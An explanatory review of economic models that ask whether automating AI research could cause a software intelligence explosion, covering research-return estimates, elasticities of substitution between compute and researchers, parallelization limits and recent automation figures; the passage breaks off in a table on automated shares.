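The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, released a takeoff model at the end of 2025 that concentrates on software research in a leading AI company. It keeps Davidson's link between effective compute and automation but separates writing code from deciding which experiments to run:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

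Experiment throughput is a CES function of coding labour and the computing power available for experiments. People and AI together supply the coding labour, through a task model like Davidson's, in which the share of tasks that are automated rises with effective compute. The estimate of when AI could replace a company's entire coding staff relies on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete.

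Research taste is the ability to choose informative experiments and learn from them. The model treats AI's taste as a minimum instead of dividing taste into tasks. Researchers with worse judgement than the AI rely on the AI's, and the others keep their own. Suppose three researchers have taste levels of 1, 2 and 4, which average 2.33. An AI with a taste of 2 raises only the first researcher's level, and the average becomes 2.67. An AI with a taste of 8 raises everyone to 8. The model represents autonomy in coding as a share of tasks, and autonomy in judgement as the quality of AI's choices compared with people's.

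If σ between coding and computing power is 0.5 and each has a weight of one half, unlimited coding at most doubles experiment throughput. Better taste in choosing experiments has no such ceiling, because it multiplies the result. An AI that chose experiments twice as well would double research effort on the same chips, even if more coding no longer helped. The model can therefore produce a very fast takeoff despite the strict limit on gains from AI coding, provided that AI's judgement keeps improving far beyond that of the best researchers.

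Whether taste can do this is much harder to test than whether AI can write code. A company learns within minutes whether a program works, but it may need months and a large training run to find out whether an experiment was worth doing. The model also assumes that researchers recognise when the AI's judgement is better than theirs and follow it without spending time checking. It leaves out the automation of chip research and of the wider economy, both of which Davidson included, so it is more cautious than his model on those two points.

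## Can AI research accelerate itself before it is fully automated?

An AI company needs time to get new chips, but it can improve its software at any time. Much of the debate about AI research therefore concerns a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI progress keeps speeding up while the numbers of chips and people stay the same. The simplest case to work out is the one in which AI already does all the research.

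### When AI does all the research

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, start from AI systems that can do the whole of AI development. Forethought, the research organisation that published the paper, describes this as everything from formulating research questions to testing and refining new systems. Human labour then drops out of the idea production function, and research effort, R, depends only on how many AI researchers the company's chips can run. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips run twice as many. So R rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to

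A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, or in other words if λ/β is above 1.

The return to research, λ/β, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles once. Suppose the return is 2 and λ is 1. When AI researchers have doubled cumulative research, the software is four times as efficient, so four times as many of them can work on the next doubling. That doubling takes twice as much research, so they finish it in half the time. At a return of 1, every doubling takes equally long, and below 1, each takes longer than the one before.

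By the long-run growth formula, the return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input, so researchers can estimate it from past progress. Eth and Davidson estimate a range of 1 to 4. Tadepalli lists several other published estimates, three of which are in the table. The last column assumes full automation and λ = 1.

| Field | Estimated return | Time for each doubling of cumulative research, relative to the one before |
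|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 1.13 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.84 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 0.54 |

Only the estimate for language models has an interval entirely above 1 (1.07 to 3.21). The estimates are also less independent than they look. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put the return at 1.2, but they note that their paper and Eth and Davidson's both draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates. All the figures come from the work of human researchers, so using them for AI assumes that progress responds to a doubling of AI researchers as it did to a doubling of human researchers.

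Full automation would also leave practical obstacles. Training a new system from scratch takes months, and many ideas need expensive experiments. Eth and Davidson see possible ways around both. They note in their summary of the paper that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the progress that adds AI researchers could also shorten the wait for results.

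### When people keep a shrinking share

If people still do a fixed share of the tasks and σ is below 1, the ceiling from the model of Aghion and colleagues, L(1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)), where α is the automated share, eventually stops the acceleration. The ceiling can still be high. At σ = 0.61, Tadepalli's baseline value, it is about 6 times the unaided human level if AI does half of the tasks and about 370 times if it does nine-tenths.

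In Tadepalli's model, AI keeps advancing in two ways as technology improves. Each unit of computing power does more research on the tasks AI can already do, and the parameter η is the percentage by which that output rises when technology improves by 1 per cent. AI also becomes able to do more tasks, and the parameter μ is the percentage by which the human-only share of tasks, 1 − α, shrinks for the same improvement. If μ is 0.5 and people start with half of the tasks, their share falls to 35 per cent after technology doubles once and 25 per cent after it doubles again, but it never reaches zero.

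Tadepalli models the two effects separately because the usual equation lets quantity make up for any lack of ability. That equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, as in the main version of Davidson's, quantity can't make up for lack of ability on tasks that AI can't do.

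Progress accelerates for good, with chips and human labour fixed, if both of these numbers are above 1:

efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/((1−σ)β)

The supply of AI labour grows as A^η, and the limit that the remaining human tasks place on research effort grows as A^(μ/(1−σ)). In the long run, research effort grows at the slower of these two rates. For research to accelerate itself, effort must grow fast enough, after allowing for duplicated work (λ), to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas (β).

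If AI efficiency improves quickly but automation is slow, AI becomes abundant and human work limits progress, as in the Baumol effect. Fast automation without efficiency progress also fails, because the lab spreads the same chips over more and more tasks. In an earlier example, a lab with 100 researchers and AI equivalent to 900 more gained nothing from automating beyond 90 per cent of its tasks. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because only they add AI researchers in his model.

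In Tadepalli's model, growth can explode even if people always have something left to do. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, steady automation at the rate θ supports growth of λθ/((1−σ)β) with a fixed number of researchers. In Tadepalli's model, automation follows technology, so θ varies and equals μ times the growth rate of technology. With this θ in the formula, the growth that automation can support is the current growth rate multiplied by the capability returns. When the capability returns are above 1 and AI labour keeps up, each growth rate supports a higher one, and technology becomes infinite in finite time although α never reaches 1.

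An explosion is therefore possible only if the human-only share shrinks, and how fast it has to shrink depends on σ. With λ = 1 and β = 0.8 (the β that Davidson's 2023 settings imply for software), each doubling of technology has to remove at least 20 per cent of the remaining human share at σ = 0.61, and at least 32 per cent at σ = 0.3.

### What recent progress implies

Technology has no natural unit, so nobody can measure η, μ and β separately. Tadepalli compares growth rates instead. He measures research input by staff numbers at leading AI companies, which have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. For efficiency, he uses a weighted average of four estimates, which gives growth of about 2.5-fold a year. Half the weight goes to the fall in the computing power that AI models need to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Dividing the logarithm of efficiency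 growth by the logarithm of staff growth gives efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

One of the four estimates, from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, is far below the others. They retrained older AI architectures with and without particular innovations, and accounted for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. A factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of the training run, and only a factor of 2.6 was independent of scale. Using only the scale-independent estimate, the efficiency returns would be about 0.1, and excluding it they would be about 1.26. Whether to include it matters because a software explosion takes place on a fixed stock of chips, where training runs can't keep growing. Cunningham and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about the low figure. Companies may have found algorithms that suit large training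 runs because they were building large runs, and they might look for other kinds if chips were scarce.

The automated share is harder to measure. Anthropic has sorted its own research on AI models into 378 categories of task, but it has published only totals. Tadepalli therefore infers the share from METR's time horizon. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Tadepalli assumes AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none of the longer ones. He estimates how research hours divide between short and long tasks from 96 METR tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. On his fit, each time the horizon doubles, AI takes over about 60 per cent of the work still done by humans.

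The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software and the rest to larger training runs, which would not contribute to a software explosion. Software alone would shrink the human-only share by about 69 per cent a year. The capability returns are estimated at 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

With automation that fast, σ loses much of its importance. Even at σ = 0, the baseline capability returns would be about 1.35.

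This result depends mostly on the 60 per cent figure, which comes from little data. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took people longer than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. METR also built the tasks as tests, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so their lengths may not resemble those of tasks in an AI lab. If each doubling of the horizon gave AI less than about 23 per cent of the remaining work, the capability returns would fall below 1. At σ = 0 the threshold is about 49 per cent. Length may also be a poor guide to difficulty. A senior researcher can decide in five minutes which project to cancel, but AI might be unable to make that decision well long after it can do a week of coding.

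Tadepalli then drew all six inputs at random from their ranges 200,000 times, with σ anywhere between 0 and 0.83. The capability and efficiency returns were both above 1 in 49 per cent of the draws. In 37 per cent only the capability returns were above 1, in 7 per cent only the efficiency returns were, and in 7 per cent neither was. He warns against reading the 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion, since he chose the ranges to span the published evidence. He puts more trust in the finding that efficiency is the likelier bottleneck, because it had the lower return in 80 per cent of the draws. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, and knowing all the other inputs would remove 24 per cent.

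This model includes only the computing power that runs AI researchers. It leaves out computing power for experiments, which may be one of the tightest limits on AI research. If that were counted as a research input, total input would have grown about 3.2-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold, and the efficiency returns would be 0.8. The model also underestimates how much AI could accelerate research, because it would treat AI that chose research directions better than any person as only more efficient at that task. It therefore leaves out the explosion driven by superhuman judgement that the AI Futures Project considers possible.

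Tadepalli concludes from the result that a government wanting to prevent a software explosion should slow efficiency progress before capability progress. A 6 per cent cut in the efficiency returns would be enough at his baseline, but it would take a 60 per cent cut at the top of his interval, so a government could hardly tell whether it had done enough.

### How strong the feedback is today

Cunningham and colleagues look at how much AI adds to research as a whole, rather than listing which tasks it can do. They break the feedback loop into links: more efficient algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces more efficient algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 per cent. The product of the elasticities is the strength of the loop. If it is above 1, an improvement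 of 1 per cent leads to a further improvement of more than 1 per cent after one trip round the loop, and progress accelerates without any more people or chips.

One calculation puts the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency, staff and computing power for experiments have each roughly tripled every year. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark results. Judging by how the index rises with training compute, each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With a return of 1, the loop between better AI and more research sustains itself if those 4.5 points also double research effort, so each point has to raise research effort by about 15 per cent.

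They have almost no direct evidence on how much a point adds, so they make a rough estimate from AI use at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8, one of the company's models, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly found that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have taken an almost twelvefold gain.

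So the loop had about 56% of the strength it needed, and that is a generous figure. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' answers are very likely too high. Speeding up engineers also increases research effort less than proportionally, because labour is only one of its inputs.

However, the 9 per cent is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful. If engineers had been only 1.2 times as productive after the first 8 points, each of the last 8 would have raised their productivity by about 16 per cent, roughly the gain the loop requires. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

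The threshold is uncertain, as is the measurement. Anson Ho has estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, rather than threefold, when the whole process of building a model is counted. In that case the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent a point, below the observed 9 per cent. But research input may also have been growing faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

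Two of the nine authors, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft in a note for METR. They say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Forecasters METR surveyed in August 2025 thought a large speed-up unlikely. The median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional forecasting record, gave 8 per cent.

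### Narrow abilities and growth spurts

The feedback loop requires AI to get better at improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues separate this narrow capability from the broad capabilities that matter to the rest of the economy, which don't appear in the condition for acceleration. So AI could in principle improve its own algorithms ever faster while getting better only slowly at tasks like running a hospital ward.

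They expect a narrow acceleration to come first, in work whose results are easy to check, such as software, mathematics and games. The acceleration might later spill over into other work, for example if a narrow system discovered an algorithm that could learn new jobs from very few examples. Without that spillover, a software explosion would leave GDP largely unchanged.

Even the narrow loop can run out of improvements. AI may be able to speed up only some parts of a training process. If two parts use the same amount of computing power and AI cuts one part's use to almost nothing, the total falls by about half, and further progress on that part adds little. A part that already runs at 50 per cent of its maximum efficiency can also at most double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, a real but temporary acceleration.

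In a METR experiment, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but hardly any more after spending a few thousand dollars on computing power. People continued to make progress, at an estimated cost of about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. This is evidence against the idea that a lab can make steady progress by running more copies of the same AI. It is less relevant to a lab that also gets better AI each year, because a more capable system might find improvements the earlier one missed. The agents' results come from a single run.

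Tadepalli treats μ as constant, which rules out such stalls. If some tasks in AI research are much harder for AI than the rest, the human-only share falls quickly until AI reaches those tasks and then stops falling, and the acceleration ends at the ceiling for that share.

### Links between kinds of research

Davidson's 2023 model linked software research to chips and to the wider economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this to a network of sectors in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. It keeps the economic loop of the earlier models, in which higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth explodes if the links between sectors and the economic loop together are strong enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

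Links between sectors can let research accelerate even when no sector would accelerate alone. Suppose, for illustration, that a 1 per cent improvement in software raises the pace of software research by 0.7 per cent and the pace of chip research by 0.4 per cent, and that a 1 per cent improvement in chips raises the pace of chip research by 0.7 per cent and the pace of software research by 0.4 per cent. After a 1 per cent improvement, the pace has to rise by more than 1 per cent for the growth rate to go up, so neither kind of research accelerates alone. But if both software and chips improve by 1 per cent, the pace of each rises by 1.1 per cent, and they accelerate together. With many sectors, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these effects has to be above 1 for research to accelerate.

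The economic loop can work even without better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues, who build on the same framework, describe how more capable AI could bring in money for more training data and chips, which would make AI still more capable. The money can be a country's GDP or one company's revenue. They leave this loop out of their calibration, partly because they expect it to be slower than the software loop. The economic loop also depends on broad capabilities, since AI that is good only at improving algorithms earns little outside AI companies.

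In a simple simulation that Davidson and colleagues fitted to trends in AI progress, output becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. They report that this result holds despite bottlenecks if the automation of tasks advances fast enough.

That condition is demanding. By the ceiling formula, if AI's share of research outside software stayed at 5 per cent and σ were 0.5, unlimited AI could raise research effort there by at most 11 per cent. Those sectors could add much to an acceleration only if AI kept taking over more of their tasks, or if σ were close to 1 or higher. The bottleneck result therefore depends on something very like Tadepalli's condition on μ holding in sectors such as chipmaking, where much of the work is physical and there is less evidence on the pace of automation than for software.

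### Why the answers differ

The papers mostly agree about the mathematics, although their findings look contradictory. One finds an explosion within six years, another finds an explosion in about half of its simulations, and a third finds a loop at about half of the required strength. Basil Halperin is an author of both the first and the third. The papers also roughly agree on the return to research in software, which Cunningham and colleagues put at 1 and Tadepalli at 1.07.

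The disagreement is mostly about how much a gain in efficiency adds to research effort. With full automation, as Eth and Davidson assume, a 1 per cent gain in software efficiency adds 1 per cent to research effort. Tadepalli's model approaches the same one-for-one relation in the long run, provided that AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. The Anthropic figures imply an increase of about 0.56 per cent, for a period when people still did much of the work. The feedback loop can be too weak for AI research to accelerate itself today but strong enough once AI does most of the tasks, so Tadepalli's result and the calibration could both be right.

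In that case, reaching a self-sustaining loop depends on chips and hiring. Until then, progress would slow if staff and computing power stayed fixed, and AI companies have avoided this by adding both every year. If that growth slowed before AI had taken over enough of the research, the loop might not become self-sustaining for a long time.

Davidson and colleagues skip this stage by starting with software research that is already fully automated. Their six years begin at that point, so the figure isn't a forecast from today. It also includes growth in chips and spending, which the other models hold fixed. That growth makes an explosion possible even where software research alone wouldn't produce one.

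Researchers also disagree about what is least known. Tadepalli finds that the rate of efficiency progress accounts for more of the uncertainty than everything else combined, while Whitfill and Cunningham point to the effect of more capable AI on algorithmic progress. Tadepalli's ranking covers only the numbers he feeds into his model. The effect that concerns Whitfill and Cunningham is part of the model's structure, which assumes that task length determines what AI can do and that AI research resembles METR's tasks. If either assumption is wrong, better data on efficiency would resolve much less than 45 per cent of the uncertainty.

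## What do estimates say about how easily AI and compute replace researchers?

Models of AI and research use very different values of σ. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for the whole economy, Tadepalli's baseline for AI research is 0.61, and Davidson chose values closer to 1 in 2023. Economists can't check these values directly, because no lab has ever had the choice between researchers and AI that could fully replace them. They rely instead on indirect evidence, such as how AI companies split spending between compute and staff, or how research in general combines equipment with scientists.

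These stand-ins measure a different σ from the one between tasks that AI can do and tasks that people must do. The σ they measure still matters because, as in Davidson's model, progress could stall for lack of chips even after full automation. While people still do some of the research, both chips and the tasks that people must do limit progress, and an estimate of one σ is weak evidence about the other.

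### Four AI companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) write research effort as a CES function of K, the computing power a company uses for experiments, and L, the cognitive labour of its researchers and any AI that can replace them. They then work out when software would improve explosively on a fixed stock of chips. Their conditions resemble Trammell and Korinek's for machines and people, except that the input that can't grow is computing power.

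If σ is above 1, progress explodes when λ is greater than β. If σ equals 1, it explodes when λ(1−γ) is greater than β, where γ is the percentage by which research effort rises with 1 per cent more computing power. If σ is below 1, it explodes only if β is negative, which would mean that a constant human staff could already produce accelerating progress. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, so in their model a σ below 1 more or less rules out a software explosion.

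The required return to research, λ/β, is high even if σ = 1. In an online discussion, Whitfill cited a press report that OpenAI spent $1 billion on research computing and $700 million on salaries in 2024. If OpenAI divided its budget efficiently, γ equals compute's share of that spending, about 0.59, and λ/β has to be above 2.4 instead of above 1. The central estimates for computer chess, computer vision and language models range from 0.83 to 1.89, all below that threshold.

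Whitfill and Wu infer σ from how companies responded to prices, following the textbook definition:

ln(K/H) = constant + σ ln(w/r)

H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of computing power. σ is the slope of the line when the left side of the equation is plotted against ln(w/r).

The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Headcounts come from the data firm PitchBook, which doesn't separate researchers from other staff. Wages come partly from financial statements and partly from job adverts and salary websites. The price of computing power is the rental price of the chips each company probably used. Whitfill and Wu set each company's research computing power at a third of its training computing power in every year, because that was the reported ratio at OpenAI in 2024. They also assume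 that AI did none of the research before 2025.

In these data σ is 2.58, so computing power and researchers are strong substitutes. At that value, a company would use about 380 times as much computing power per employee if chips became ten times cheaper relative to salaries.

Whitfill and Wu also estimate a version that accounts for the growth of AI models. A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so as a company's largest models grow, its experiments may have to grow too. They therefore replace K with the number of experiments the company could run at close to the size of its largest model. In this version σ is −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments produces no extra research.

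An invented example shows how the same records can give both answers. A company's salaries stay constant while computing power becomes ten times cheaper. Its largest model needs 100 times as much computing power as before, and it also uses 100 times as much research computing power per employee. If the researchers' tool is measured in computing power, σ is 2, because a tenfold fall in price came with a 100-fold rise in use per employee. If it is measured in frontier experiments, σ is 0, because each experiment now costs ten times as much and the company runs the same number per employee.

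The choice between the two estimates therefore depends on whether researchers can keep learning from experiments of a fixed size. Whitfill and Wu see a case for each. They have better data for the computing-power version, but if that version were correct, adding training computing power to the regression should not change the estimate, and doing so changes it completely.

The frontier-experiment version also has a serious problem. Research computing power is assumed to be a third of training computing power throughout the data, so each company appears to run the same number of frontier experiments every year. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their estimate from this version could be badly wrong if the true ratio has changed. Under that assumption, their regression can only test whether companies with the same training computing power employed fewer people when salaries were high relative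 to chip prices. They didn't, but companies that were expanding quickly might well have hired at almost any salary.

Whitfill and Wu repeat both estimates on different samples and with different methods.

| Sample or method | σ, computing power | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
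| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Relative prices predicted from local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as similar in every case, but 0.89 is below 1, which implies complements rather than substitutes. The estimate from 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so it is also compatible with values below 1. The results for frontier experiments are more consistent, though they all rely on the fixed ratio of one third.

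The regression behind the high estimates would also overstate σ by attributing too much of the growth in computing power to falling chip prices. Companies bought far more computing power over this period partly because they had found that larger models worked better. Whitfill has also conceded that σ may change over time, which would be a problem for both versions.

### Equipment and scientists

Data on research outside AI go back much further. In *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) estimated σ between research capital and research labour in the United States from 1968 to 2019. They measured output by patent applications and labour by the hours of scientists, engineers, technicians and similar workers. They measured capital by adding up past research investment, assuming that it loses 15 per cent of its value each year.

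The two best-fitting versions give a σ of 0.76 and 0.79. When output is measured by productivity growth, σ is about 0.6, and when it is measured by highly cited patents, σ is between 0.5 and 0.8. Scientists and research capital therefore look like fairly mild complements. The result depends on how the equations allow the productivity of capital to change over time, and nobody can observe that change. Versions that fit the patent data less well give values from 0.74 to 2.5.

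AI's effect on research at such a σ depends on which input it adds to. Growiec and colleagues give capital a weight of one third because they have no reliable data on its share. With that weight, if AI does everything scientists do and the equipment stays the same, unlimited AI raises research effort at most 13-fold at σ = 0.7 and 81-fold at σ = 0.8. If AI only adds equipment for the same number of scientists, the limits are 2.6-fold and 5.1-fold.

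Growiec and colleagues offer another explanation for falling research productivity. They calculate that the effective supply of research capital grew more slowly than that of research labour, so ideas may have become harder to find mainly for researchers without better equipment. When they measure output by patents, the overall productivity of research fluctuates around a constant average. When they measure it by productivity growth, as Bloom and colleagues do, the productivity of research labour falls. The evidence for a lower β therefore depends on counting patents, which companies may have become more inclined to apply for.

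Their capital stock is also a rough measure of laboratory equipment, because research investment in the US national accounts includes salaries. Applying their σ to chips and AI researchers is a further extrapolation, but unlike most estimates of σ, theirs is at least for research.

### Can a lab run short of experiments?

Epoch AI has argued that a shortage of computing power could end a software explosion early. It found no good estimate of σ for AI research, so it used Oberfield and Raval's estimate of 0.7 for capital and labour in US manufacturing. It concluded that at this value an explosion would end before software became ten times more efficient.

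In his reply, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson first calculated how much faster AI software could improve if a lab had unlimited cognitive labour but only its current chips, giving the two inputs equal weight.

| σ between computing power and cognitive labour | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 4 |
| 0.71 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 32 |
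| 0.87 | 102 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 |

Estimates from the wider economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which covers most of the table. Davidson gives several reasons why they may not apply to AI. In the data behind them, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies by a factor of only about two, whereas an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that AI would progress six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

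Factories also have fewer ways to economise on the scarce input. An AI lab can run smaller experiments, design them better or stop unpromising ones early, but a washing-machine factory has no obvious equivalent to these options. Over longer periods, companies can reorganise production around whatever has become abundant, so long-run estimates of σ tend to be higher. Davidson thinks AI researchers might reorganise in this way within days or weeks.

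Most of these arguments show that estimates of σ from factories are unreliable, not that the true value is higher. Davidson gets his range by using his own judgement of the maximum speed-ups in the last column. He finds a maximum below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, so he puts σ between 0.83 and 1. But that judgement depends on how much unlimited intelligence could achieve with today's chips, which is the question in dispute. Davidson says that a sceptic could accept and defend a low maximum.

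He also concludes that computing power would probably not hold back an explosion until late. The CES function suggests that it would matter somewhat earlier. With ten times as much cognitive labour, research speeds up 2.8-fold at σ = 0.83 and 3.2-fold at σ = 1, a small difference. With a thousand times as much, it speeds up about 10-fold and 32-fold, so the shortage of computing power removes about two-thirds of the gain.

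Forethought gives a better argument. Researchers need experiments, and computing power is only a means of running them. If better algorithms halve the computing power that a model of a given ability requires, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on such models and twice as many AI researchers. Both inputs then double, so it no longer matters how well one can replace the other.

Suppose the number of AI researchers a lab can run grows in proportion to A, while the number of experiments grows as A^e, with e between 0 and 1. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input eventually determines research effort, so the growth rate of A becomes proportional to

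A^(λe−β)

Progress keeps accelerating if λe is greater than β. Whitfill and Wu consider the case e = 0 hopeless. At e = 1 the condition becomes λ > β, which is the condition that applies under full automation without any bottleneck. Davidson's 2023 settings imply β = 0.8 for software, so with λ = 1, e has to be above 0.8.

At σ = 1, where the lab can make up for some of the missing experiments with more thinking, the condition is λ(1 − γ + γe) > β. With OpenAI's reported spending, e has to be above 0.66. The threshold for e is therefore similar whether σ is exactly 1 or a little below it, and a good estimate of e might help forecasters more than a better estimate of σ.

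If useful experiments always have to be close to the size of the largest models, e is zero. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms then don't change the number of experiments, because they improve the largest training run and the experiments by the same proportion. Davidson doubts that useful experiments have to be that large. He argues that over the past ten years the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell, yet algorithmic progress did not slow.

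That is good evidence against a σ near zero for frontier experiments. It's weaker evidence against a σ of, say, 0.8, because the steep rise in the number of researchers over the same years may have compensated. There is also evidence for a low σ. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the efficiency gains they could explain to changes whose benefit depends on the scale of the training run, and a researcher limited to small experiments would probably have missed much of that benefit.

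Allowing for this uncertainty, Davidson gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more chips.

### Why many copies may not mean faster research

Even a lab with plenty of chips might not be able to use all of its AI researchers at once. The duplication parameter λ captures part of this problem, but it puts no upper limit on the speed of progress. At λ = 0.5, a millionfold increase in research effort speeds up progress a thousandfold, and another millionfold increase speeds it up a thousandfold again.

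Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible. He argues that a robot factory would not double its productivity in ten minutes, however many of today's engineers it hired, because they would have to find, implement and test improvements, and much of this has to happen in order. So he adds another input, which he calls parallelization technology, meaning the tools and methods that let researchers divide up work, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. One example is Anthropic's systems for coordinating teams of AI agents.

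Trammell assumes that effective research effort equals whichever is scarcer, the raw amount of research labour and equipment or the amount that the available technology can coordinate. That is a σ of zero between the two. If AI research is fully automated and the amount that a lab can coordinate grows as A^p, the condition for lasting acceleration is λp > β, just as it was for experiments. Three outcomes are possible:

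- If p is at least 1, coordination keeps up with the growing number of AI researchers and the usual results hold.
- If p is below 1 but above β/λ, progress still explodes, but more slowly.
- If p equals β/λ, automation can raise the growth rate of technology but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely.

He gives two reasons why AI research has such a limit. Some computations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more experiments at once without making any of them shorter. Researchers also have to learn from each other's results and avoid duplicating each other's plans. They can't get around the limit by trying everything at once, because a model with 10 trillion one-bit parameters has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings.

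AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. A new copy starts with everything the others know, and copies can share code and experiment logs without training. Trammell therefore expects automation to bring a large but limited one-off improvement in coordination. But copies of one system also share its biases. He suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have.

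This limit affects forecasts of speed most directly. In Davidson's 2023 example, 100 million AI researchers double software efficiency in about two weeks. The example assumes that they can divide 4 million years of work into pieces that each take two weeks or less, which isn't possible if even one essential training run takes a month.

Past data provide almost no evidence about p. Trammell thinks a lack of researchers has usually limited progress more than a lack of ways to coordinate them, so the limit would not show up in historical growth rates. He still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, and his limit doesn't apply to every way AI could speed up research. For example, each copy of an AI could also become more intelligent and choose better experiments.

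### What would measure σ directly

An experiment could replace much of this guesswork by giving groups of AI agents a well-defined problem, such as reducing the cost of training a small model, and a fixed time to work on it. Some groups would have 100 times as many agents, some 100 times as much computing power for experiments, and some 100 times as much of both. Researchers could estimate λ from the groups with more of both, because the ratio between the inputs stays the same. They could then estimate σ from the groups with only more agents.

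A trial that varies research inputs can be far more informative with AI agents than with human staff, because it can change the inputs by much more. Doubling an input barely distinguishes one elasticity of substitution (σ) from another. But with equal weights, a hundredfold increase in one input raises research effort 2-fold at σ = 0.5, 10-fold at σ = 1 and 30-fold at σ = 2.

Holding time fixed also matters. METR's agents made little further progress on NanoGPT after spending a few thousand dollars. Extra effort may have had diminishing returns, or the agents may have used up the easy improvements, and we can't tell which from a single run. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for the same period, then repeating the test with better coordination tools to see how much the limit changes.

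Such an experiment would use small models, so it would not settle the dispute over frontier-scale experiments. To settle that, a company would have to test how many of the improvements researchers found at small scale still work in a very large training run, which few organisations could afford. Measuring σ between people and AI would also require varying human researchers' hours, ideally in teams whose agents can finish whole tasks alone.

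Whitfill and Wu wrote in August 2025 that they planned randomised trials to measure σ. On 29 July 2026, Trammell was still presenting his experiment as a proposal, and he said the question of how well research can run in parallel "has barely been studied".

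## Is AI replacing or assisting researchers today?

No one has measured the elasticity of substitution between AI and researchers, σ, but several organisations have tried to measure how much research work AI already does. Some of their figures approximate the automated share, α. Others estimate the multiplier M, the factor by which AI raises each researcher's output, or show which human tasks slow down the rest. Many of the newest figures come from AI companies, which decide what to publish about themselves.

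### How much of the work AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research its model Claude carries out. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which had listed more than sixty AI research tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. At level 3 the AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5 it works with no person involved.

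Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at level 3 or above, and no area had reached level 5.

These three values of α are very different. Under the models' strict definition, α at Anthropic was still zero. The table shows the maximum research effort under each reading, assuming unlimited AI and researchers who move to the remaining tasks.

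| Work counted as automated | α | Ceiling at σ = 0.5 | Ceiling at σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 5 only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
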